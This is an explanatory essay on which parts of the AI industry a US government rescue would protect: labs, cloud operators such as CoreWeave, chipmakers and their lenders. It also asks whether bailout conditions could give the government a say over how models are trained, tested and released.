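# Which Part of the AI Industry a Government Rescue Would Save, and Whether It Would Buy Influence over AI Safety

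## Who builds, hosts, equips and finances AI, and what counts as a rescue

A government rescue is public help that protects a firm or its lenders from losses they would otherwise bear. One could come up in the artificial intelligence industry because companies are building data centers, the warehouses of specialized chips that train and run AI models, well before they earn the revenue that must eventually pay for them. Since the autumn of 2025 they have borrowed a growing share of the cost. If that revenue falls short, several different kinds of business could ask the US government for help. Public money often comes with conditions, so a rescue might give the government some say over how companies train, test and release their most capable models. Whether it would depends a good deal on which business gets the money.

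### The five possible recipients

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from other companies. Some of it comes from neoclouds, which are specialist cloud companies that buy AI chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rent them out. CoreWeave and Nebius are two examples. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave increased its revenue from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, but lost $1.2 billion that year.

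The hyperscalers are Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, the largest general cloud companies, and Meta, which builds on a similar scale for its own use. They earn large profits from older businesses. The categories overlap, because Alphabet and Meta also train their own models, and several hyperscalers rent capacity from CoreWeave while competing with it. The hyperscalers also have partners who own or finance particular sites. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group that opposes any AI bailout, describes one such arrangement in its 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Meta worked with the bank Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to raise $30 billion of debt for a single data center. The debt sits in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its borrowing.

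Chipmakers equip all of these firms, and the most important by far is Nvidia, which designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI computing. The last group, lenders, is the hardest to identify. It includes banks, bondholders and private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend outside the banks and the public bond markets. A loan's lenders can also change after it is signed. In May 2026 CoreWeave took out a $3.1 billion loan backed by its computing hardware. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, described the loan as the first of its type that investors could trade on a secondary market. A rescue may therefore save investors who bought the debt cheaply a week before.

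### One payment, followed through the industry

When someone pays for a ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI needs computing power to answer their questions, and it buys some of that power from CoreWeave. CoreWeave (2025) reported with its third-quarter results that by autumn 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend up to about $22.4 billion with the company. CoreWeave's customers generally sign take-or-pay contracts, so they pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025 the average contract ran for about five years.

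CoreWeave borrows against a contract like this to buy chips, which it installs in a building it usually leases. The customer's payments then have to cover the debt, the rent and the electricity. All of the GPUs come from Nvidia because the customers' contracts require it. Nvidia is paid near the start, but the lenders are repaid over years, so they depend on the lab to keep paying.

For the three months to September 30, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest expense of $846 million, or about 23% of revenue. It planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, nearly three times the revenue it expected that year. Its debt was already near $47 billion (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). That debt makes sense only if customers honor contracts that stretch well into the future. CoreWeave put the revenue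 still to come from those contracts at $132.5 billion.

Customers and suppliers also finance the operator. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027. If the operator fails, a customer that has paid in advance or a supplier that has extended credit can lose money, much as a lender can.

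The recipient of government money is therefore a poor guide to who benefits. Public money for a struggling lab may pass within weeks to a cloud operator and then to the operator's lenders. Help for the operator may keep a lab's machines running even if the lab itself receives no money.

### Who gets paid when a firm fails

A firm may seek a government rescue because it is illiquid or because it is insolvent. An illiquid firm cannot pay a bill that is due now, although its assets are worth more than its debts. An insolvent firm owes more than its assets are worth, even if it has plenty of cash for now.

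A hypothetical cloud operator has $10 billion of debt. It owes $6 billion to secured lenders, who have first claim on its chips and contracts, and $4 billion to bondholders, who have no collateral. If the chips and contracts are worth $12 billion but the firm has only $200 million in the bank when a $1 billion repayment falls due, it is illiquid. A short-term loan would cover the shortfall, and the lender could reasonably expect the money back.

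If the value of the firm's assets now falls to $7 billion, the secured lenders are paid first and recover their $6 billion. The bondholders share the remaining $1 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. If the government then gives the firm $3 billion, all of it goes to the bondholders, who recover in full. A $3 billion loan that ranks equally with the bonds also benefits the bondholders, but by less. Assuming the firm still holds the cash, $4 billion is left after the secured lenders are paid, with $7 billion of claims on it, so the bondholders and the government each get 57 cents on the dollar. The government loses about $1.3 billion, and the bondholders gain the same amount.

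Real firms have more layers than this. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of unsecured notes at 9 percent interest and closed a $2.6 billion delayed draw term loan, which a borrower draws in installments. When a subsidiary with its own chips and contracts takes out a loan, its lenders generally have a claim on those assets ahead of the parent company's noteholders. The lenders can also pursue the parent if the loan has recourse, but a non-recourse loan limits them to claims against the project.

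In a crisis it may be impossible to tell which condition a firm is in, because the answer depends on what its chips and contracts are worth. The Open Markets Institute claims that several large technology companies spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years but replace them every two or three, which would mean that their accounts overstate the value of the hardware. CoreWeave's experience in 2026 suggests that older chips can hold their value. Rents for older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter, according to company figures reported by Gulf News. But those rents were set during a boom, so they are weak evidence of what the same chips would earn if a large lab stopped paying and its capacity came onto the market all at once.

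Under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, an insolvent AI company can usually keep operating, and its creditors are kept from collecting, while the parties negotiate a plan to reduce or postpone its debts. *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block 1992) explains that a court can impose the plan on creditors who object, provided that none of them gets less than they would in a liquidation. Cheryl Block, then a law professor at George Washington University, thought of this as a private bailout, in which the people with money at stake make the sacrifices. In a public bailout, taxpayers make sacrifices too. Anyone who argues for a public bailout therefore has to show what it would achieve that a court-supervised reorganization would not.

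### The forms of help

Governments have a fairly short list of ways to put money behind a firm, and each one relieves somebody different first.

| Form | What the government does | Who gets relief first |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Buys new shares in the firm | The firm and its creditors; existing shareholders own a smaller part |
| Loan | Lends when private lenders refuse or ask too much | The firm, then whoever has the next payment due |
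| Guarantee, or backstop | Promises to pay a debt or lease if the debtor does not | The lender or landlord; the debtor can borrow more cheaply |
| Purchase of debt | Buys existing loans or bonds from their holders | The sellers; the firm itself receives no new cash |
| Advance purchase of capacity | Pays or commits now for computing time later | The cloud operator, which can borrow against the contract |
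| Market-wide lending | Lends on common terms to all eligible borrowers | Lenders and borrowers across the market |

The last row is the only one in which no official has to pick a company. The Minneapolis Fed's *Bailouts are good*, an account of work by the economist Javier Bianchi, separates "systemic" bailouts, which cover every institution when the whole financial system is in distress, from "idiosyncratic" ones for a chosen few. A systemic program could save many AI lenders even if no one in government had decided to rescue AI.

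How much of this counts as a bailout depends on the definition. Casey and Posner (2015), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, use the term for government payments, including loans and guarantees, to private parties that are short of liquidity. They intend it to cover uncontroversial cases as well as scandalous ones. Block defines a bailout more broadly, as any government assistance meant to help an enterprise in financial distress and prevent its failure, whether or not money changes hands.

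That breadth lets her divide bailouts into overt and covert. Overt bailouts are explicit and usually consist of direct aid, loans or guarantees. In 1979 Congress authorized the government to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of debt for the carmaker Chrysler, on condition that its banks, workers, suppliers and others with a stake in the company contributed at least $1.43 billion in concessions and other help. Chrysler repaid the guaranteed loans early, and the Treasury made $311 million from rights to buy Chrysler stock that it had received in the deal. Block still counts this as a bailout because the public had carried a risk that commercial lenders refused. The case also shows that a guarantee can come with demanding terms.

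Covert bailouts help a firm through tax breaks, looser regulation or protection from foreign competitors. When the Reagan administration raised tariffs in 1983 on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimeters, the order did not name Harley-Davidson, the only American company making engines of that size. Block also counts the "failing firm" defense in antitrust law as a covert bailout, because it lets a company buy a failing rival in a merger that the authorities would otherwise oppose. A hyperscaler's purchase of a collapsing lab could raise that issue, while other covert help, such as tax credits for data centers, does not require a collapse. The costs of covert bailouts are also harder to trace. In a later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block argues that a tally of dollars authorized or spent cannot capture what such measures cost the public.

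She also usefully distinguishes bailouts by timing. Most famous bailouts are retrospective, meaning that the firm is already in trouble. A prospective bailout protects an industry beforehand, and her best example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Industry witnesses had told Congress that they would not go into nuclear power without protection. The Act capped nuclear power companies' liability for an accident and backed them with up to $500 million of government money. Several decades later, an AI executive made a remark that belongs in the same category.

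### The backstop episode of November 2025

Early that month Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live event, as Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* reported. She suggested that the US government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) reported that the benefits she had in mind were cheaper borrowing and a higher loan-to-value ratio, which is the share of an asset's price that the buyer can borrow. For example, if a government promise persuaded lenders to advance 90 percent of the cost of a $10 billion data center instead of 70 percent, the owners would have to find only $1 billion instead of $3 billion.

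Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point. On November 6 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five major model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," and said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) reproduced his post. On November 7 unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration either, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*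 (2025).

Altman denied requesting two different kinds of help, which much of the public argument had treated as one. A guarantee on data-center loans is arranged in advance and protects the lender. The building may belong to another company, and a healthy lab might want a guarantee because it makes expansion cheaper. A bailout comes after a lab gets into trouble and keeps that particular company in business. Sacks's point about the other model companies is a decent reply to a request for a bailout, but it barely addresses loan guarantees.

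It may not settle the second either. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht agrees that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI, but he finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, given how many deals depend on the company. Still, he doubts that a bailout was ever likely, because OpenAI employs few people, other firms could use its data centers, and the public dislikes the industry. He thinks OpenAI gains mainly from the impression that the government would step in, which reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support.

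The official position has shifted. Within weeks Sacks was warning that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. The Open Markets Institute treats this as an early hint of a bailout campaign, though such a warning commits no one to a bailout. By June 2026 Sacks had left his post and was arguing against federal equity stakes in the leading AI companies, while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Shares can carry votes, unlike a loan guarantee. The same two questions apply to any of these proposals, whatever its sponsors call it: whom does the money save, and what may the government then decide?

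## Where the financial strain is and which firms would need help first

Four figures help show which AI companies are under financial strain: the price of insuring their debt, the debt they must soon repay, their interest bill compared with their operating income, and their dependence on a few customers.

Credit default swaps (CDS) give the price of insuring a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On November 25, 2026, CoreWeave's five-year spread was 1,314 basis points, so insuring $100 of its debt cost $13.14 a year. *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on the German investment site AktienCheck, compared this with 501 for SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, and 93.7 for Alphabet five days earlier. Oracle,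 a database company that now builds data centers for OpenAI, was at 356 on November 25 and reached a record 371 on November 30, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), on the same site. Spreads for three of these companies were lower in mid-October, when ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) put CoreWeave at about 1,038, SoftBank at 424 and Oracle at 288.

Bond yields give much the same ranking. *Oracle Anleihe* also reported an analysis of how much the extra yield investors demand on 110 bonds rose in the three months to early December. The median rise was 557 basis points for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, 178 for Oracle's and 118 for the debt of data-center projects, but only 30 for chipmakers and 18 for the large cloud providers. Investors were much more worried about the builders that borrow most heavily than about the companies that sell them chips.

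CoreWeave comes first because its operating income doesn't cover its interest and much of its debt falls due soon. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $207 million, according to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. That was about a quarter of its $846 million net interest bill. Press accounts disagree about when its debt falls due. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* gives $4.4 billion by the end of 2026 and another $6.2 billion in 2027, while Globes gives nearly $11 billion for 2027 alone. Either way, the company has more than $10 billion to repay or refinance by the end of 2027. At the end of September, it still had $5.7 billion of unused credit and was meeting all of its lenders' financial tests, and its management expected to have enough money for the following year.

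CoreWeave's customers are only partly reassuring. Besides OpenAI's roughly $22 billion, Meta has committed $35 billion through 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Deutsche Bank estimated in October that investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's contracted future revenue (UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*). The other third depends on weaker firms. Oracle relies even more on a single customer, since OpenAI makes up half of its order backlog, according to HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*.

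The November comparisons don't cover the frontier labs or the credit funds. The nearest substitutes are revenue growth for the labs and the behavior of their own investors for the funds. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI może prowadzić do globalnego kryzysu finansowego*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, said in its 2026 annual report that many private-credit funds were receiving large numbers of withdrawal requests and that some had blocked withdrawals.

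| Possible recipient | Five-year CDS spread, basis points | Earnings, cash or debt | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab: Anthropic | No figure | Revenue of $16.8 billion in Q3 2026 | New money from investors |
| Neocloud: CoreWeave | 1,314 (Nov 25, 2026) | Operating income of $207 million against net interest of $846 million, Q3 2026 | Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia |
| Large cloud company: Oracle | 371 (Nov 30, 2026) | $125.3 billion borrowed at Aug 31, 2026; spent $5.4 billion more than it took in that quarter | OpenAI |
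| Hyperscaler: Alphabet | 93.7 (Nov 20, 2026) | Cloud revenue up 103% in Q3 2026 | Its older businesses |
| Chipmaker: Nvidia | A record on Nov 25, 2026; no level given | Revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to Oct 25, 2026 | Hyperscalers and neoclouds |
| Investor: SoftBank | 501 (Nov 25, 2026) | No figure | The value of OpenAI |
| Lenders: private-credit funds | No figure | Some had blocked withdrawals by the BIS's 2026 annual report | Their own investors' patience |

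### Why an implied default probability is not a forecast

Reuters and the data site ROIC used CoreWeave's spread of 1,314 basis points to derive a 68 percent probability that the company would default within five years. A standard approximation gives a similar number. If bondholders recover a fraction *R* of what the company owes them after a default, a spread *s* implies a yearly default rate of *s* / (1 − *R*) and a five-year default probability of 1 − e^(−5*s* / (1 − *R*)). Analysts commonly assume that *R* is 40 percent. With *s* at 13.14 percent, the yearly rate is 21.9 percent and the five-year probability is about 67 percent.

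The recovery rate is a guess, though. The same spread would imply a 58 percent probability if bondholders got back 25 cents on the dollar, and 81 percent if they got back 60 cents. The implied probability rises with the recovery rate because the seller loses less in a default, so default must be more likely to justify the same premium.

The calculation also treats the whole premium as payment for expected losses, but sellers charge extra for taking the risk. A bank that has lent heavily against one tenant may also buy insurance simply to keep its exposure within limits, which pushes up the spread even if nobody's view of the tenant has changed. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley analysts thought that banks making construction loans for sites that Oracle would rent were probably a key driver of trading in Oracle's swaps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit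 protection nearing record high* (2025). The market is also thin, and on October 15, 2026 data vendors put CoreWeave's spread at anything from 1,038 to a peak of 1,194.5, as ABC Money reported, because each collects prices from different dealers.

Banks' estimates are far lower. The data firm Credit Benchmark, which collects them, found a 4.8 percent probability that a neocloud would default within a year (Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*). At that rate, the probability of default within five years is about 22 percent. The figure describes neoclouds as a group, and CoreWeave may well be riskier than most, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to plan around 68 percent. CDS spreads are more useful for ranking companies and tracking changes in opinion than for estimating the probability of default.

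### How one company's trouble reaches another

Many AI companies invest in, supply and buy from one another. A cloud company may buy shares in a lab that has promised to rent computing power from it, and the cloud company or its partners may then borrow against that promise. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such circular deals made since 2023 in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 13, 2026. It counted about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, linked to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue, according to Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026). Realtid's *IMF* adds that most of the equity came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies.

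The promises therefore exceed the investments by about $450 billion, and the weaker companies will have to earn much of that from their own customers. If one of them fails, its investor can lose both the value of its shares in the company and the sales it expected to make to it.

The IMF was less worried a year earlier. Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in October 2025 that equity was financing most of the boom, so a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system. Borrowing has since become a bigger concern. Hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond issuance has risen from less than 1 percent in 2024 to 10 percent now.

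The BIS has followed a similar path. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom*, by BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided AI firms met high earnings expectations. The BIS's annual report later that year named the sustainability of the boom as one of four pressure points for the world economy. It put the five largest hyperscalers' AI spending across 2025 and 2026 at more than $1 trillion, which exceeded their earnings and free cash flow, the cash a business has left after investment (Shivam (2026), in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*). A BIS study in July argued that competition leads to overbuilding because each company expects only a few winners and so spends heavily. It added that the more the industry builds, the larger the productivity gains it needs to justify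 the cost (The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*). By October 27, another BIS publication, Eren's (2026) *Building AI on credit*, was describing how companies finance a rising share of their spending with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

In October 2026 Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted that more than 80 percent of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030, the bleakest forecast for any single group. It calculated that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12 percent return. It expected AI revenue attributable to data centers to be at most $3.6 trillion (IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026)). It also expected less than half of AI revenue to go to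 companies that own much of the infrastructure.

That forecast would count a neocloud bought by a healthy competitor as one that no longer operates independently, so it is not a prediction of mass bankruptcy. The $8.5 trillion includes a return for shareholders, and companies can cancel spending they have only announced. In June, Gartner (2026) had forecast that neoclouds would take 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. The two forecasts are consistent if a few large neoclouds absorb most of the others.

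### Four events that could lead to a request for help

A lab might miss its revenue plan. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to leaked figures from its investor meetings that The Daily Upside reported. It had risen 140 percent the quarter before. Quarterly growth of 45 percent is still very fast, but a lab that had signed computing contracts expecting 140 percent would soon be unable to pay its bills. The lab would run short of money first and ask its investors for more. Once it tried to renegotiate its contracts, its suppliers would be in trouble too.

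If the lab were OpenAI, Oracle would be badly placed. Oracle said on November 20 that its OpenAI contract was fully financed, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. But even if Oracle can pay to build the data centers, OpenAI still needs money to rent them. S&P rates Oracle BBB−, one step above junk, and a downgrade could force funds limited to investment-grade debt to sell its bonds. The lab would probably ask for public money first, but Oracle and its lenders would have strong reasons to support the request.

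An operator might instead find that it cannot refinance its debt. CoreWeave is the obvious candidate among the large operators. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 percent in late November, and its chief executive has said that it does not intend to borrow without collateral at such rates. Yet banks were preparing a new $4.5 billion loan for it at 7 to 7.5 percent, according to Globes, because that loan was secured by chips reserved for Meta and would be repaid from Meta's payments. A smaller neocloud without a customer as creditworthy as Meta would probably fail earlier.

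Nvidia has often helped neoclouds to borrow, but that support has become less certain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said the company would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds, as Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding* reported. The investor Steve Eisman expected neoclouds to lose Nvidia's backing, whereas Vasu Kasibhotla, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, had said the day before Huang resigned that the next chief executive would keep supporting them (finanzen.at's *NVIDIA-Krise* (2026)). Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, since neoclouds and one other customer segment together make up almost half of its revenue. If Kasibhotla is wrong, the neocloud operator would ask the government for help, and its unsecured bondholders would have the most to gain.

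A fall in demand for chips looks unlikely for now. Kress said in November that customers renewing contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper chips were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for the newer Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). But most demand comes from a few buyers who could change their plans together. The BIS warned in its annual report that if hyperscalers slowed their spending, many borrowers along the supply chain might struggle to replace the lost revenue and service their debts.

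Nvidia would lose sales in such a slump, but it would be unlikely to fail early. In its latest quarter it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. The neoclouds would suffer sooner, because rents would fall while their interest payments stayed the same, and the chips they had pledged to lenders would lose value. The hyperscalers might even have more cash, since they would be spending less. So if chip demand collapsed, the chipmakers' customers and smaller suppliers would probably ask for help well before Nvidia did.

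Investors could also pull their money out of credit funds. A fund can limit withdrawals, so it doesn't have to collapse in a week as a bank can, but it would then have little new money to lend. Half-finished data centers would be in danger first, because they need more loans before they can earn any rent. Their developers would ask for construction finance. The credit funds, and the insurers that invest in those funds, would ask the central bank for a lending program open to the whole market, and neither they nor the developers would need to mention AI.

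### Contagion and strategic importance

One argument for a public rescue instead of bankruptcy is contagion, meaning that the firm's failure would spread losses through the financial system and cut off credit to companies outside AI. Another is strategic importance, the claim that the country needs what the firm provides, for defense or to compete with China, and could not replace it quickly.

The usual reply to the contagion argument is that technology firms are not banks. A bank's depositors can demand their money at any time, so a rumor can empty it within days, and its failure can leave other businesses unable to pay wages. CoreWeave has no depositors, and its chips would keep running in bankruptcy. A product manager at Credit Benchmark told Kulp that he expected a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers.

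Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to share this confidence. On October 21, 2026, he dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom, even as technology shares were falling around the world (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). The figures for neoclouds support his view. CoreWeave's debt of about $47 billion is small beside the more than $500 billion of AI-related debt that companies issued in 2026 alone, $279 billion of it from the hyperscalers. A total loss on CoreWeave's debt would hurt its lenders but would be too small to bring down the banking system.

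The IMF's stress test gives him some support. Banks' capital held up in a scenario that combined an AI slowdown with a recession, although banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with weak capital, up from 18 percent in the 2025 test (Lianhe Zaobao's *IMF警告全球金融风险升高 AI市场调整与网络攻击成隐忧*). The IMF also said that a fall in AI asset prices would not necessarily threaten stability on its own, but it was concerned that heavy borrowing, concentrated investments and circular deals could make the fall much worse (Bentzien (2026), in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*). It cited the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had made large AI bets with borrowed money. After the fund lost money in July, its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell assets.

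Some of the debt is also hard to see. In March 2026 the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* described "shadow borrowing", in which a hyperscaler signs a long lease and private-credit funds hold the debt that its rent repays. Most of that debt does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Bessent could be right that no neocloud is large enough to cause a crisis and still be too confident about the boom as a whole, because outsiders cannot easily work out who would bear the losses.

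The warnings from the IMF and the BIS give little support to the case for rescuing an individual AI company, because both describe losses that spread through lenders, investors and a general fall in spending. If hyperscalers cut their budgets, saving CoreWeave would not bring the orders back. Market-wide lending would address the spreading losses more directly, and help for a bank or insurer that had lent too much might too. Among AI companies, Oracle has a stronger contagion argument than any neocloud, because it owes far more and a downgrade would trigger forced sales of its bonds.

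The strategic case for a rescue is strongest for the frontier labs and the chipmakers. A bankrupt lab's models would survive, but its researchers might leave for competitors within weeks, and a court cannot order them to stay. Nvidia would be even harder to replace, though it is the least likely to need the money. The case for neoclouds is weaker because another operator can take over a working data center, and the government could buy computing time there if it needed some. A government that fears a foreign buyer can also block a sale without paying the company's creditors. The case for rescuing neoclouds is stronger during a shortage, when customers have nowhere else to go. Greg Clark, a technology executive whom Kulp interviewed, warned that spare capacity was very difficult to find.

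### When the firm is not American

Nscale, a British neocloud that Nvidia has also backed, expected to report a net loss of $1.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (Chauhan, in *Neoclouds, AI stocks slide again as Nvidia turmoil rattles sector*). If it needed a rescue, it would presumably ask the British government first. Nebius, which has its head office in Amsterdam, would presumably ask the Dutch government, and SoftBank would ask the Japanese government.

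The company's home government may have less at stake than other governments. The data centers may be in another country and serve American labs, while banks and insurers in a third country hold the debt. Each of those governments could reasonably prefer that another one pay. Washington might also help a foreign operator to keep an American lab's computing power available, or help American lenders directly and leave the operator to the courts in its own country. SoftBank's case would be especially awkward, because a request to Tokyo could result from losses at OpenAI, which Japan does not regulate.

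## How to judge whether a rescue buys influence over model development

A government that pays for a rescue gains influence over model development only if it can change what a lab trains, how the lab tests and secures a model, or whether the lab releases it. A control right is any legal power to decide, veto, inspect or appoint. A government could hold many control rights over an AI company, on matters such as executive pay or office locations, without affecting the company's models.

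Anyone judging a proposed rescue can ask five questions. The answers below are good or bad for a government that wants influence over models. A government that only wants to calm the credit markets might be content with the bad ones.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the money after one or two further payments? | Mostly the firm that accepted the terms | Mostly lenders, landlords or suppliers who promised nothing |
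| Does the recipient itself decide which models to train and release? | Yes, its own managers approve training runs and releases | No, it rents machines to the company that decides |
| Does it need the money enough to accept the terms? | Its only alternative is bankruptcy | A bank would lend to it on easier terms |
| Do the terms outlast repayment? | They run to a fixed date or stay in the firm's charter | They lapse once the firm repays, and it may repay early |
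| Can the government see a breach and punish it? | Inspectors can read training and test records and stop a release | The firm reports on itself, and the government has to sue afterward |

The recipient's role matters most. A rescue can do well on every other question and still give the government no say over models if the rescued firm only rents out machines. The firm could try to pass the terms on to the AI labs that are its customers through a flow-down clause in their contracts, but the labs would have to agree.

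Repayment may matter more for a lab than it did for Chrysler, which repaid its guaranteed loans early. A lab is most likely to have the cash to repay when its newest models are selling well, which is also when a government worried about those models would want a say in their development. Terms that end on repayment could therefore lapse within months at a successful lab, though they could last for years at a struggling one.

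Tracing the money also means looking for guarantors. If Nvidia has guaranteed a cloud operator's lease, public money that keeps the operator solvent saves Nvidia from having to pay it, even though Nvidia is not a party to the rescue. The columnist Daniel Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, put Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees at $118 billion. He opposes AI bailouts, but he took the figure from Nvidia's disclosures.

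### When a firm will accept the terms

A firm has reason to accept a rescue with conditions attached if

R − C ≥ O

where R is the rescue's value to the firm, C is what the terms would cost it, and O is the value of its best alternative, such as a private loan, a sale or a bankruptcy reorganization. The most that the government can ask for is therefore a set of terms that costs the firm R − O.

That amount can be much smaller than the sum the government provides. If a bank would lend a firm $10 billion for a year at 12 percent and the government offers the same loan at 6 percent, R − O is only $600 million. A lab that expected to lose $1 billion by delaying its next model three months would borrow from the bank instead. If no bank would lend, the same $10 billion might save the company, and the lab would probably accept the delay.

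The value of the alternative also depends on who is choosing. Shareholders who would get nothing in bankruptcy will accept almost any terms that leave them with something. Secured lenders can more easily refuse, because they expect to recover most of their money from the collateral. This value can also change quickly, since a lab that cannot pay its bills may find a new investor within days. The government therefore has the most leverage just before a payment falls due and should get its terms in writing then.

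A low C makes agreement easy, but it can also mean that the government has bought very little. If the firm would have done everything in the agreement anyway, the terms cost it nothing and don't change what it does.

For a cloud operator, C includes the profit it would expect to lose by imposing the government's terms on its customers. This gives C = D + pV, where D is the direct cost of compliance, V is the profit the operator expects from a customer, and p is the probability that the terms drive that customer away.

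Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue is worth $6 billion to an operator (R) and that its best alternative, a sale to a competitor, is worth $3 billion. The government wants the operator to rent computing power only to labs that let outsiders test their models before release. Complying would cost the operator $0.3 billion directly, and it might also lose its one large lab customer, which is worth $8 billion in future profit. If there is a 40 percent chance that the lab will leave because of the condition, the total expected cost of complying (C) is $3.5 billion. R − C is then $2.5 billion, which is less than the sale is worth, so the operator should choose the sale. If the chance is 20 percent, C falls to $1.9 billion and the rescue is the better deal. The two options are worth the same when the chance is just under 34 percent.

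That probability depends on the market and on the contract. A customer with a take-or-pay contract can't simply leave, but the operator usually can't rewrite the contract on its own either. The new terms would therefore apply mainly at renewal, when the lab is free to leave, though during a chip shortage it may have nowhere else to rent. The government could also remove the reason to leave by imposing the same condition on every operator, but a government that can do that is regulating the industry and may not need a rescue.

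### The same $10 billion, paid to three recipients

In this invented example, a lab rents its computing power from one operator, which has borrowed heavily to buy chips. The government has $10 billion to spend and could give it to the lab, the operator or the operator's lenders.

If the lab gets the money, it spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other costs, and keeps $2 billion in reserve. The operator pays $4 billion of its $6 billion to its lenders, spends $1.5 billion on chips, electricity and rent, and keeps $0.5 billion.

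If the operator gets the money instead, it repays $6 billion of debt, spends $3 billion on chips, electricity and rent, and keeps $1 billion. The lab receives no cash, but the machines it rents stay on.

The government could also buy $10 billion of the operator's loans from the lenders at face value. If those loans were trading at 70 cents on the dollar, the lenders would receive $3 billion more than the market price. The operator would still owe $10 billion, but to the government.

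| | Paid to the lab | Paid to the operator | Paid to the lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's reserves | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Lab's staff and other costs | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Operator's reserves | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Chips, electricity and rent | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| Operator's lenders | $4 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| Control rights the government could gain | Access to test results, security inspections, a board seat, a veto over releases | Audits, approval of new spending, reserved computing time, reports on who uses the most computing power | Loan payments, the right to declare a default, a claim on the chips |
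| Say over models | Direct | Only through the operator's contracts with the lab | Almost none |

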